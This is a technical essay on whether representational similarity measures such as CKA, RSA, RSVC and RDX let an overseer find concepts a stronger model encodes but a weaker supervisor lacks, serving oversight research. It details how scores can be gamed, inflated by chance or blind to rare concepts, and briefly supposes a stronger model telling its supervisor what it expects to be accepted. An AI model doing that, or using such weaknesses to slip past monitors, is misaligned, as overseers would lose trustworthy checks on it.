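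Training can also change CKA scores with little effect on accuracy. Davari and colleagues retrained a network so that a map of the CKA scores between its layers formed pictures of their choice, including a Christmas tree and a goblin. Accuracy started at 85.9% and fell no lower than 85.3%. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes joining a network to itself with a linear layer and training that layer to lower the CKA at the join. The score dropped below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially the same. For comparison, separately trained ResNets in the same study had an average CKA of 0.92 after a linear layer translated one network's activations for the other.

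Language models can also be trained to have low CKA with one another. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), models trained this way still produced very similar outputs.

Developers do not normally train models to lower their CKA, and Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. They advise particular caution when nobody knows how a model was produced. The results are also a reason not to use a similarity score as a training target, since a model can meet the target without changing what it computes.

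Yamins and Nayebi show in *Contravariance Theory* that duplicated features can lower the score without any deliberate manipulation. Suppose a layer in one network has M identical neurons for concept a and one for concept b, while a layer in another network has one for a and M for b. If the next layer in each network divides the weights on the copies by M, both networks compute the same function. If the concepts are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the CKA between the two layers is 2M/(M² + 1), which is 0.20 for 10 copies and approaches 0 as M grows.

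Activity that the network does not use can also lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two identical representations and adds strong noise, spread over many dimensions, to one of them. CKA then falls to the order of √(k/P) or less, where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation and P is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.1.

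### What similar outputs guarantee

Low scores are sometimes right, and under some conditions they must be. Klabunde and colleagues note that if two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the difference. The converse, that different representations imply different outputs, does not hold in general, as the altered copies show. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) prove a limited version of it for the last hidden layer in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*.

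A language model turns this layer into predictions by computing one number, a logit, for every possible next token, and then converting the logits into probabilities. The logit distance d between two models is the square root of the average squared difference between their logit vectors. If the last hidden layer has m dimensions, then

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of their m main directions. Read the other way, a low mean CCA implies a large d. With 1,000 dimensions, μ = 0.01 and a mean CCA of 0.9, d² is at least 1. At this layer, then, CCA cannot give a low score to two models with nearly identical logits.

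The theorem requires more possible outputs than dimensions, which most language models satisfy, and it requires the representations to use every dimension. Most of the results also require the two layers to have the same width, but a small supervisor and a large model usually have different widths. The guarantee weakens when μ is tiny, as it will be if some directions hardly affect the logits.

This result is less useful to an overseer than it appears, because a supervisor that is worse at the task already gives different outputs. A low score at the last layer is therefore expected and does not point to a missing concept.

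A second theorem in the paper shows that if a linear probe can read a concept from the stronger model's last hidden layer, a probe on the supervisor's last hidden layer can read it too, with an error of at most ½‖A‖²d². The factor ‖A‖ measures how strongly the probe has to amplify the logits to read the concept. So when the logit distance is small, the stronger model's last hidden layer can linearly encode a concept that the supervisor's lacks only if that concept barely shows in the logits.

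Similar probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. Researchers usually measure the difference between two sets of predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives very little weight to unlikely outputs. Nielsen and colleagues bound d² by the KL divergence multiplied by 4(ln τ)²/τ, where τ is a lower limit on every probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor is more than 23 million.

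To show the consequence, they trained a teacher network to recognize 33 classes of bird and to encode an attribute of each picture, such as the colour of the crest. They then trained student networks to imitate only the teacher's class predictions, using either the KL divergence or the logit distance (one version of which adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones).

| Network | Correct class | Correct attribute, by linear probe | Mean CCA with the teacher |
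|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on logit distance (absolute) | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on logit distance (squared) | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing would identify the attribute correctly 3% of the time. The KL student classified birds as well as the teacher but had lost nearly all linearly readable information about the attribute, and its low CCA score reflected this loss. So a low score can reveal a missing concept that accuracy doesn't reveal, at least when the two networks share a design and width.

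Yamins and Nayebi also give reasons to expect similar representations. They prove that if two networks match up to a linear map at a late layer, and their earlier layers contain no redundant neurons, then the earlier layers almost always match too, down to individual neurons. (In transformers, the main stream of activations that runs through all the layers matches only up to linear maps.) The more closely trained networks fit these conditions, the less realistic it is to assume that two equally good models encode their concepts in unrelated ways. Whether trained networks fit them is an open question. The result may not apply to a weaker supervisor anyway, because its outputs need not match the stronger model's.

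### High scores between different networks

Besides the false alarms that low scores can cause, high scores can falsely reassure an overseer. One cause is too few inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximate formula for the CKA of two unrelated random matrices. With N inputs and P neurons in each layer, it is P/(P + N + 1), so 500 inputs and 4,096 neurons produce a score of 0.89.

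Scores on real data can be just as misleading. When Murphy and colleagues compared magnetic recordings of people's brain activity with image classifiers, the usual CKA score stayed the same after they shuffled the data so that the recordings no longer matched the images. A corrected version gave scores of about zero for both random and shuffled data. An overseer can use the corrected version, repeat the comparison with shuffled inputs as a control, and collect more inputs.

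More data does not solve every problem of this kind. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The networks' early layers had fairly high CKA with one another, but their filters looked very different, and linear probes showed that the layers were not equally useful for classification.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what an observer can read from a group of neurons and how the neurons divide up the work in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, some with an extra objective that pushed each neuron to specialize in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. CKA was 0.976 both among the ordinary networks and between the ordinary and specialized ones. RSA and Procrustes showed no significant difference either.

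Bertram and colleagues compared the internal organization by treating each neuron as a point, positioned according to its responses to the inputs, and measuring how well the shapes of two such clouds of points matched. This score fell from 0.958 to 0.502.

Measures that ignore rotations will miss most of this, because a rotation can turn specialized neurons into mixed ones. If an overseer only wants to know which concepts a layer encodes, it may not matter how those concepts are distributed among its neurons. But the two kinds of network behaved somewhat differently on unfamiliar inputs. When the experimenters blurred the digits heavily, the ordinary networks classified 32% of them correctly and the specialized ones 28%.

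## How the choice of inputs decides the answer

The two kinds of digit network behaved alike on clean images but differed somewhat on blurred ones. Similarity scores likewise depend on the inputs, so the third premise, that the inputs exercise the concept, can fail even with a perfect measure.

### Concepts that few inputs contain

A concept can be strong wherever it occurs and still have little variance if few inputs contain it. Suppose a fraction p of the inputs contain the concept. Its value has mean 0 and variance 1 on those inputs, and is exactly 0 on the rest. Its variance over the whole set is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. If one program in a thousand contains the concept, its variance is a thousandth of what it would be if every program did.

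The table applies this to the ten-concept example, in which the models share ten concepts of variance 1 and the supervisor lacks an eleventh. The RSA column assumes squared distances and Gaussian values, as before.

| Inputs that contain the missing concept | Linear CKA | RSA | Stronger model's variance explained by supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.909 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.9995 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
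| 1 in 100 | 0.999995 | 0.9996 | 0.999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99999995 | 0.99996 | 0.9999 |

The supervisor lacks the concept completely in every row, but the drop in CKA is nearly a million times smaller in the last row than in the first because the drop depends on the square of the concept's variance. A random sample of 1,000 programs also has a 37% chance of containing no program with the concept, in which case no measure can detect that the supervisor lacks it.

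Language models do have concepts this rare. *SharedSAE* (2026), which fits one sparse dictionary to four language models, lists entries that were active on only 20 to 99 of 100,000 tokens. For each listed entry, the 15 tokens that activated it most were the same in all four models. These concepts are shared, but exclusive concepts are probably no more common, because a weaker model has less capacity and has often seen less data, and rare concepts seem the most likely to be missing from it.

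Sparse autoencoders also have trouble with rare concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) checked whether dictionaries trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had entries for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had an entry depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data. Larger dictionaries had entries for rarer concepts, but even one with 34 million entries was incomplete.

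### Choosing inputs for an unknown concept

An overseer could solve this by picking inputs that vary widely in the concept. For running time, half the programs could be ones that become extremely slow on a worst-case input. But to pick those programs, the overseer would have to suspect that running time matters, and could then label the programs and train an ordinary probe. Choosing the inputs therefore takes much of the knowledge that a similarity measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

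One way to reduce this circularity is to select inputs on which the two models' answers differ, which requires no guess about the concept. How much this helps depends on how often they differ. Suppose the models disagree about 10% of programs, including every program with the concept. The concept then appears in one in 100 of the disputed programs, compared with one in 1,000 of all programs. If the shared concepts keep their variance, this moves the comparison up one row in the table, where CKA is still 0.999995. If the models disagree about only 1% of programs, the concept appears in one in ten of the disputed programs, and regression at least has a chance of detecting it.

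Choosing inputs on which the two models disagree also misses some concepts. On a yes-or-no question, a supervisor that lacks the concept will often be right by luck. If the stronger model encodes a concept without using it in its answers, or gives the answer it expects its supervisor to accept, the two models agree. Disagreements have many causes, so a low score on disputed programs doesn't by itself indicate a missing concept. The small judge may reject a correct program because it reasons badly about information it has.

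Another option is to run both models on a huge and varied collection of programs and look at individual programs instead of the average. In the last row of the table, regression predicts the stronger model's activations perfectly for 999 programs in 1,000. Sorting by prediction error would put the remaining programs at the top, about 1,000 of them in a collection of a million.

Real layers are noisier than this, and unusual inputs can have large errors for other reasons. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. For common English words, they measured how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours two models shared. Models shared fewer neighbours for less frequent words, in a pattern that suggested noise proportional to one over the square root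 of a word's frequency. A word 100 times rarer would then have ten times the noise. Bangachev and colleagues attribute this to scarce training data. An overseer's list of badly predicted inputs would therefore tend to contain many rare inputs whether or not a concept was missing, so the overseer would have to compare them with other equally rare inputs.

### Vowels in fifteen languages

Researchers usually cannot tell whether one set of inputs gives a better answer than another, because they do not know the right answer. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, used vowels because an independent answer exists for them. The sound of a vowel depends largely on the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which track how high and how far back the tongue is. Standard signal processing can measure both resonances from a recording, so each vowel can be placed as a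 point in a plane. The distances between these points give an arrangement of the vowels that does not depend on the models under test.

Khaous and Wisniewski computed this arrangement for fifteen languages and used RSA to compare it with 27 representations. Each row of their matrices was a vowel category, averaged over many recordings. The median score was 0.90 for pretrained speech and audio models, 0.85 for simple spectral features, 0.50 for untrained networks, and 0.33 for an image model never trained on sound.

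They then asked how much the choice of vowel categories affects the gap of 0.0545 between a pretrained speech model and a spectral baseline. Their English data has 28 vowel categories, from which they drew 500 random subsets at each of several sizes. Two analysts who each picked five categories at random would report gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the 0.0545 gap itself. Changing the number of categories from 5 to 28 moved the average gap by only 0.005.

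A single draw was more reliable when it had more categories. The standard deviation of the gap across draws fell from 0.144 with five categories to 0.023 with twenty. But there was no easy way to recognize a misleading set. Four statistics describing how well a set covered the vowel space explained only about 10% of the variation in the gap. With five categories, limiting the draws to sets about as spread out as those of real languages removed only about a fifth of the variation.

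Merging categories also hid some of the advantage of the stronger representations. When Khaous and Wisniewski reduced the 28 English categories to 12, the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest gained 0.03. An overseer who averaged programs by broad topic might make a weak supervisor look better in the same way.

A language model comparison more often has one row per input, so the overseer has no categories to choose but still has to decide which inputs to include. In the vowel study, discarding very short vowels, a routine cleaning step, changed the gap in Polish from −0.047 to −0.002. In Russian, it removed many of the weakened vowels that were the reason for including the language. An overseer who discarded programs that took too long to run would likewise remove many of the inputs needed to study the concept of running time.

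Some conclusions held across these choices. Pretrained models had an advantage over spectral features with RSA, CKA and Procrustes. The rankings of all 27 representations had a correlation of 0.93 between two random draws of 14 English categories. Without the untrained networks and the image model, which are easy to rank, the correlation was 0.84. With five categories it fell to 0.31. Rankings of languages, by contrast, changed a good deal with the minimum vowel length or the distance formula.

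These numbers come from one domain, and the results on which categories to compare come only from English. They still suggest that an overseer could rank several candidate supervisors more reliably than measure any one supervisor's distance from the stronger model. Such a ranking is of limited help, because finding an exclusive concept depends on the size and cause of a particular gap.

### From one dataset to another

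An overseer who knows how similar two models are on one large dataset can only partly predict how similar they will be on others. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed linear CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, then correlated the scores from one dataset with those from another. The correlation averaged 0.756, so the scores on one dataset predicted a little over half of the variation on another. Scores for moderately similar pairs varied the most across datasets. Photographs of aircraft and two sets of medical images gave patterns of similarity that matched those of hardly any other dataset.

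How well the scores carried over depended mainly on the training objective. They were most consistent for models that had learned from images without labels, and least consistent when one model had learned to classify images and the other to match images with captions. Architecture and model size mattered less. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model to particular categories, so its representations carry over less well to images outside those categories. They also note that the effects of the objective and the training data are hard to separate in their sample, because only the image-caption models had trained on the largest datasets.

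The link between similarity and performance also depended on the dataset. On datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, models with similar representations had similar accuracy. On ImageNet, many pairs of models did well despite low similarity.

So a comparison on general text gives an overseer weak evidence about how similar models are on computer programs. Language models mostly start from the same objective, predicting the next token, so their similarities may carry over from one kind of input to another better than those of vision models, but the study did not test this.

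### A claim that models converge

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if they differ in design, training data and kind of input. If the hypothesis is right, a supervisor would have fewer gaps as it improved.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" drew its main evidence from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model processed the images and a language model processed the captions. The score for each image-caption pair was the number of its ten nearest neighbours in one model that were also among its ten nearest in the other. More capable language models overlapped more with vision models. CKA scores also tend to rise with model size, but part of that rise could be due to chance.

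### How high a score can get by chance

The CKA of two unrelated random matrices approaches 1 when neurons far outnumber inputs, as the example with 500 inputs and 4,096 neurons showed. This chance score comes mostly from the diagonals of the two tables that CKA compares. Diagonal entries are squared lengths, so their products are positive and add up, while the other entries have random signs and their products mostly cancel out.

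The chance score also rises if only one layer gets wider. Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 columns with others of 10 to 250,000 columns. By the approximation they cite, the chance CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. So a stronger model can appear closer to the same supervisor only because its layer is wider.

Debiased CKA corrects for this by removing the diagonals and adjusting the centring to match. Its scores can be slightly negative. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that randomly re-pairing the two models' inputs gives an average debiased CKA of exactly 0. With 1,024 inputs, a typical chance value is about 0.001. For ordinary CKA, the average after random re-pairing is √(d₁d₂)/(N − 1), where N is the number of inputs and d₁ and d₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions of the two layers. With 1,024 inputs,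 this average is 0.05 if each layer has 50 effective dimensions and 0.10 if one has 50 and the other 200.

Searching for the best layers inflates scores further. Researchers seldom know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare all pairs and report the highest score. Two models with 32 and 64 layers have 2,048 pairs. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 3.4 standard deviations above the average. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but it still grows as models get deeper. In the vowel study, Khaous and Wisniewski estimated that choosing the best layer accounted for 46% of the reported margin between deep models and single-layer baselines.

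Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both width and layer search by shuffling:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order for all its layers, so that its rows no longer match those of the other model. Compute the highest score again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times (they use 200 in their synthetic tests), and find the threshold c that only 5% of the results exceed, counting s among them.
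4. Report (s − c)/(1 − c), or 0 if s is below c.

A perfect match still scores 1, and a score that chance could explain becomes 0. The correction can also change which of two models looks more similar to a third. If one has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.10, and the other has a raw score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.25, their calibrated scores are 0.44 and 0.40.

### Which trends survived

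Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Models increasingly agreed on which inputs were close to each other, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, and acknowledge that a lack of evidence for global convergence does not disprove global convergence.

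Bangachev and colleagues offer a possible explanation. If two models encode the same few attributes of each object but at different strengths, objects that share many attributes will be close together in both. The exact distances will differ, much as reweighting a shared concept changed CKA in the ten-concept example.

Shi and colleagues argue that the correction may have removed the CKA trend. The chance level of CKA depends on a layer's effective dimensions, and the layer pair with the highest chance level sets the threshold, even if another pair has the best real match. If this threshold grows faster with model size than the raw score, the trend disappears or reverses. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correlation between CKA and model size went from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration. In the Pythia family, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold, the correlation barely changed. When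 Shi and colleagues calibrated scores at a fixed depth instead of searching for the best layers, the trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. This reopens the question of whether models converge globally, but it doesn't establish that they do, because two of the families had only three sizes each.

Preprocessing can also change the answer. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activation values before scaling each vector to length 1. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, the trends with model size reversed in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family. The correlation went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So the neighbour trend remains after calibration but can still depend on other choices, such as preprocessing.

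Researchers also dispute what "local" means. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the shortest total length of links. Agreement on these links also rose with capability after calibration, and the paper presented this as evidence of global convergence. The trend weakened as the comparison required link lengths to match more closely. But the tree includes every input's link to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those that two models shared, so the tree comparison mostly repeats the local one.

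Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether the neighbour agreement was local. With only 1,024 inputs, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and they may be only loosely related to it. When they searched for the ten nearest neighbours among 15 million inputs, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap remained stable when they used the nearest 1% instead. For example, both models might group cars together, but the vision model might match a photograph of a car with other cars in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with other captions about the same make of car.

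The best-supported claim is that vision and language models agree on broad categories. They agree poorly on fine distinctions and weakly on exact distances. Researchers have not settled whether the global arrangements of their representations converge as the models grow.

### When both models read the same text

A supervisor and a stronger model usually read the same text, and models that do so agree much more than a vision model and a language model do. Koepke and colleagues found that two OpenLLaMA language models, with 3 and 13 billion parameters, remained strongly aligned in the larger collections where agreement between vision and language collapsed. When they compared captions of images from the same category, six language models from different families ordered the distances in nearly the same way, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98. Shi and colleagues compared copies of Pythia-410M trained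 from different seeds and found that their neighbour overlap hardly changed as the number of inputs grew from 256 to 16,384.

An overseer should therefore expect two language models to score high and not be much reassured when they do. In a set of 1,024 programs, a concept found in one program per thousand appears in about one, so there is no other program to group with it. In a set of a million, about 1,000 programs have the concept, and the stronger model might group them while the supervisor scatters them. But they are only a thousandth of the set, so the average overlap would change by a few thousandths at most. To notice the difference, the overseer would have to look at the overlap for individual programs.

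The overseer needs to know what score this supervisor and this stronger model would get if the supervisor had all of the stronger model's concepts. Shuffling the inputs doesn't provide this, because it estimates the score of two unrelated models, and two language models are already known to be related. For two models of the same size and design, the difference between training runs gives a rough estimate, which is why Ding and colleagues used it as their threshold. But a small supervisor and a large stronger model also differ in width, depth and how tightly they pack their concepts, so their score could be well below 1 even with no concept missing. Estimating that score would require a second supervisor of the same size that is known to have all the stronger model's concepts, and an overseer who had one would use it in place of the first.

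## From one score to particular differences: RSVC and RDX

If the overseer had such a baseline and the supervisor scored well below it, a concept might be missing, but the overseer would not know which one. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend et al., 2025) contrasts measures such as CKA with methods that compare individual concepts.

The fourth premise requires a method of that second sort. The method must work in one direction at a time, to separate what only the stronger model encodes from what only the supervisor encodes. It must also produce something a person can inspect, such as a set of inputs that have the concept. Two methods for image models, RSVC and RDX, meet both requirements. RSVC extracts concepts from one model and tests whether the other model's activations predict them. RDX looks for groups of inputs that lie close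 together in one model and far apart in the other.

### Predicting one model's concepts from the other

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares two image classifiers one object class at a time. A researcher could use this method to look for concepts that only the stronger model encodes.

1. Take images that the models assign to the class, cut each one into 16 patches, and run the enlarged patches through both models. A patch usually shows fewer things than a whole image, which makes it easier to interpret.
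2. Factor the stronger model's activations as Y ≈ UW. Each of the ten rows of W is the direction of one concept, and each column of U lists how strongly that concept is present in every patch. The strengths are never negative.
3. Predict U from the supervisor's activations X, by finding the weights V that minimize (1/n)‖XV − U‖² + λ‖V‖₁. The second term is a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.
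4. Correlate the predicted strengths with the actual ones on new images. A correlation near 1 means that the supervisor's layer contains the concept in linear form. A correlation near 0 marks a candidate exclusive concept.

Ordinary regression between layers gives one score for all of Y, while RSVC gives one for each concept. But RSVC can only score concepts that the factoring finds, and with ten concepts per class, the weakest ones are probably in the part of Y that UW doesn't reproduce.

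The prediction uses all of the supervisor's activations because two models may divide the same information differently. One model's dictionary might have a single concept for a dog's ears and snout, while the other's might have two. Matching concepts one to one would understate the similarity. When Kondapaneni and colleagues tried one-to-one matching, it usually gave lower scores than the regression.

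### The same-model baseline and the replacement test

Even the stronger model's own activations do not predict U perfectly, because the factoring is only approximate. RSVC therefore uses the same kind of regression to predict U from Y as a baseline. The overseer can learn little about the supervisor from a concept that scores low in both regressions. In the experiments, the same-model scores were clearly higher than the cross-model ones, although some important concepts in vision transformers were hard to predict even from their own model.

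A low correlation may also be harmless if the errors fall on images where the concept does not matter. The replacement test checks this. The researcher replaces one column of U with the supervisor's prediction of it, multiplies by W to rebuild the activations, and feeds them into the last layers of the stronger model. The researcher then compares the result with a run that uses the stronger model's own prediction of the same column.

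As the correlation fell, the rebuilt activations moved further from the baseline. Replacing a concept changed the stronger model's output probabilities only if the concept was important to that model's decisions, no matter how badly the other model predicted it. The measure of importance is how much the output changes as the concept's strength rises from zero to its actual value.

Intervening on the stronger model lets an overseer discard differences that this model does not act on. It doesn't show whether the supervisor uses the concepts it encodes, because the supervisor is left unchanged.

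### A pink square

To test RSVC on a known difference, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on photographs of birds. For one copy, they pasted a pink square onto 70% of the images of the common eider, a duck, so the square helped to identify that species. For the other, they pasted it onto half of the images of every species, so it was useless for telling species apart. Both copies classified about 34% of the test images correctly.

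One of the first copy's concepts for the eider responded mainly to the pink square. The second copy's activations predicted this concept with a correlation of about 0, but they predicted two other eider concepts well, one for the bird's black and white plumage and one for a background of water. RSVC therefore detected the planted difference without reporting differences in the two concepts the copies shared.

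The conditions were favourable, though. The square was vivid, every eider image in the test set had one, and the experimenters knew which class to examine. The test set was designed to satisfy the third premise, that the inputs exercise the concept.

### What larger models encode that smaller ones do not

Two of the real comparisons pair a smaller model with a larger one from the same family (ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-S with ViT-L). A third pairs ResNet-50 with ViT-S. The table gives one poorly predicted concept from each of the first two pairs and two from the third. Accuracies are for ImageNet.

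| Predicting model | Model with the concept | Concept, as the researchers interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (70.6%) | ResNet-50 (79.8%) | volleyball players in action, with hands and arms near the net |
| ViT-S (81.3%) | ViT-L (85.8%) | grey whales floating level with the surface |
| ResNet-50 (79.8%) | ViT-S (81.3%) | mixed fruit that includes strawberries |
| ViT-S (81.3%) | ResNet-50 (79.8%) | hands lifting a barbell |

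To interpret such a concept, a person looks at the patches where it is strongest and the patches where the other model's prediction of it is too high or too low. In the whale example, ViT-S's predictions were too high for whales that were breaching or raising their tails, which suggests that ViT-S does not separate active whales from calm ones. The last row shows that a model can lack a concept that a slightly less accurate model has.

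Some concepts were both important and nearly unpredictable, but they were not the main source of differences. Most concepts had correlations above 0.6. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly through many concepts of medium similarity and medium importance, whose effects add up. A list of exclusive concepts would omit these, because the other model partly has them. An overseer may therefore need to rank concepts by how well the supervisor encodes them, instead of sorting them into present and absent.

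Some of the medium scores also come from ordinary variation between training runs. Two copies of the image model DINO, fine-tuned on the bird photographs with different seeds, had an average concept similarity of 0.89. DINO and MAE, which were pretrained on unlabelled images by different methods, averaged 0.80. The gap between these two averages, 0.09, is smaller than the 0.11 gap between the two DINO copies' average and a perfect score of 1.

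Another experiment is less encouraging for an overseer. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on the bird dataset without its 169 classes of waterbird, then refitted only its final classifier on all the species. Its accuracy was 25%, against 34% for a model trained on all the classes. Yet RSVC found only slightly more dissimilar concepts than it had between two models trained from different seeds. Adding photographs of cars to the training data produced many more, among them a racing stripe found on one type of Ford Mustang. The model that had never trained on cars also had more concepts that the other could not predict, but these were mostly hard to interpret.

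### When the prediction fails but the concept is there

The regression in step 3 is a linear probe with concept strengths as its labels, so it fails in the same cases as other linear probes. If a supervisor's layer holds a and b separately, as in the XOR example, the regression would give a correlation of 0 for a XOR b.

Superposition also lowers the correlations. In the earlier example with 4,096 concepts in 512 neurons, a supervisor that lacks none of the concepts would typically get a correlation of about √(1/8), or 0.35.

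The penalty on the weights can also make the regression miss a concept that the supervisor spreads across many neurons. With standardized activations and the λ of 0.1 used in these experiments, the formula sets every weight to zero if no single neuron has a correlation above 0.05 with the concept. If the supervisor spreads a concept evenly over 768 uncorrelated neurons, each neuron's correlation with it is 1/√768, or 0.036. Ordinary least squares would recover the concept perfectly with enough inputs, but the sparse regression would recover nothing. The same-model baseline can't be relied on to reveal this failure, because the stronger model may concentrate the concept in a few neurons. An overseer should therefore follow up each low correlation with other probes, including a non-linear one. RSVC makes this possible because U supplies the labels that the supervisor could not.

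The number of exclusive concepts also depends on the settings. When Kondapaneni and colleagues raised the number of concepts per class from 10 to 20, the number of dissimilar concepts rose disproportionately. A count of exclusive concepts therefore means little unless it is reported with the settings.

### Finding groups that only one model forms

RSVC factors each model separately, and similar models tend to give similar concepts, which can hide a small difference between the models. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduced RDX to search for the difference directly. RDX involves no training and has four steps.

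1. For each input i, rank all the other inputs by their distance from i, once in the stronger model and once in the supervisor. Call the ranks of input j r_Y and r_X. Ranks make the two models comparable even if one has much larger activations.
2. Compute g = tanh(γ(r_Y − r_X) / min(r_Y, r_X)) for every pair. A negative value means that the pair is closer in the stronger model.
3. Convert g into an affinity, exp(−βg), and cluster the inputs so that pairs with high affinity tend to fall in the same cluster. Discard the cluster with the lowest average affinity, since the models roughly agree about it.
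4. From each remaining cluster, pick the image and neighbours with the highest total affinity, and show them as a grid of nine.

The division in step 2 gives more weight to disagreements about near neighbours. Suppose one pair has rank 500 in the stronger model and 600 in the supervisor, and another has ranks 1 and 101. The ranks differ by 100 in both cases. With γ = 0.1, g is −0.02 for the first pair and almost exactly −1 for the second. With β = 5, their affinities are 1.1 and 148, so the first pair has almost no effect on the clustering.

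Swapping the models gives the groups that only the supervisor forms. An overseer needs these too, because a concept the supervisor lacks can appear either as a group it scatters or as a group it should have split.

### Threes, fives and eights

The clearest demonstration uses a small network trained to recognize only the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared an early version of the network (94% accurate) with the final version (98% accurate). They first applied three standard methods to each version separately.

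Non-negative matrix factorization, which RSVC uses for ResNets, and k-means clustering each gave nearly the same image grids for the two versions. A sparse autoencoder gave different grids, but they were misleading because the weaker version's looked less mixed. The project's web page, also called *Representational Difference Explanations*, has a matching game in which readers guess which version each grid came from.

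The factorization had picked up the difference. Both versions had a concept for 5s, but the early version's concept responded more to 3s and 8s than the later version's did. These responses were weak, and a grid usually shows only the images with the strongest responses. Researchers who interpret a dictionary entry from its top examples can therefore miss how two models differ.

RDX found groups of similarly drawn 3s, 5s and 8s that only the early version placed together. In the other direction, it found unusual 3s and 5s that only the final version grouped by digit, but no group of 8s. In a separate check, linear classifiers trained on the two versions agreed on 98% of the 8s, 95% of the 3s and 95% of the 5s, which is consistent with this result. *Representational Difference Distillation* (Mugisha and Irakiza, 2026) reproduced the comparison with the original code.

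### Deleted concepts and unknown differences

A test with bird photographs comes closest to the overseer's problem. Kondapaneni and colleagues described each of 5,000 images by its predicted scores on 112 human-named properties, then deleted one property and compared the shortened description with the full one. If the properties were uncorrelated and had equal variance, CKA between the two descriptions would be √(111/112), or about 0.996.

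When "spotted wing" was deleted from a description of birds, RDX showed groups in which the shortened description mixed birds with and without spots but the full description did not. Another factorization method produced grids that looked the same for both descriptions and were unrelated to spots. RDX also recovered planted differences between digit classifiers, such as whether a network had learned to treat upside-down digits as separate classes.

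This test is easier than a real one because every column was already a named property and the researchers knew which one they had removed. Even so, the grids could be misread. With "yellow back" deleted, the shortened description seemed at first to group colourful birds better, but a closer look showed that it mixed yellow-headed birds with black backs and black-headed birds with yellow backs.

They then compared models whose differences they did not know. On photographs of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys, the image model DINOv2 had separate groups for tan gibbons and for gibbons with white cheeks. The groups found only in its predecessor, DINO, depended more on the setting, such as siamangs lying in grass or assorted primates behind a fence. Linear classifiers on the two models were almost equally accurate, at 92.1% and 91.8%, so comparing accuracy would have revealed little about these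 differences.

They also compared CLIP with a version fine-tuned on wildlife photographs, using images of four species of maple. In the five grids specific to the fine-tuned model, 43 of the 45 images belonged to the main species in their grid, compared with 25 in CLIP's five grids. Only some of these differences affected classification. On a grid of mostly silver maples, a classifier trained on the fine-tuned model got eight of nine images right, while one trained on CLIP got four. Both classifiers did reasonably well on the grids of red and silver maples in autumn colours.

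### What alignment removes

Neighbour ranks change when a model stretches one direction of its layer, so RDX can report a concept that both models encode but only one emphasizes. The researcher can first look for the matrix M that maximizes the CKA between XM and Y, then run RDX on XM and Y.

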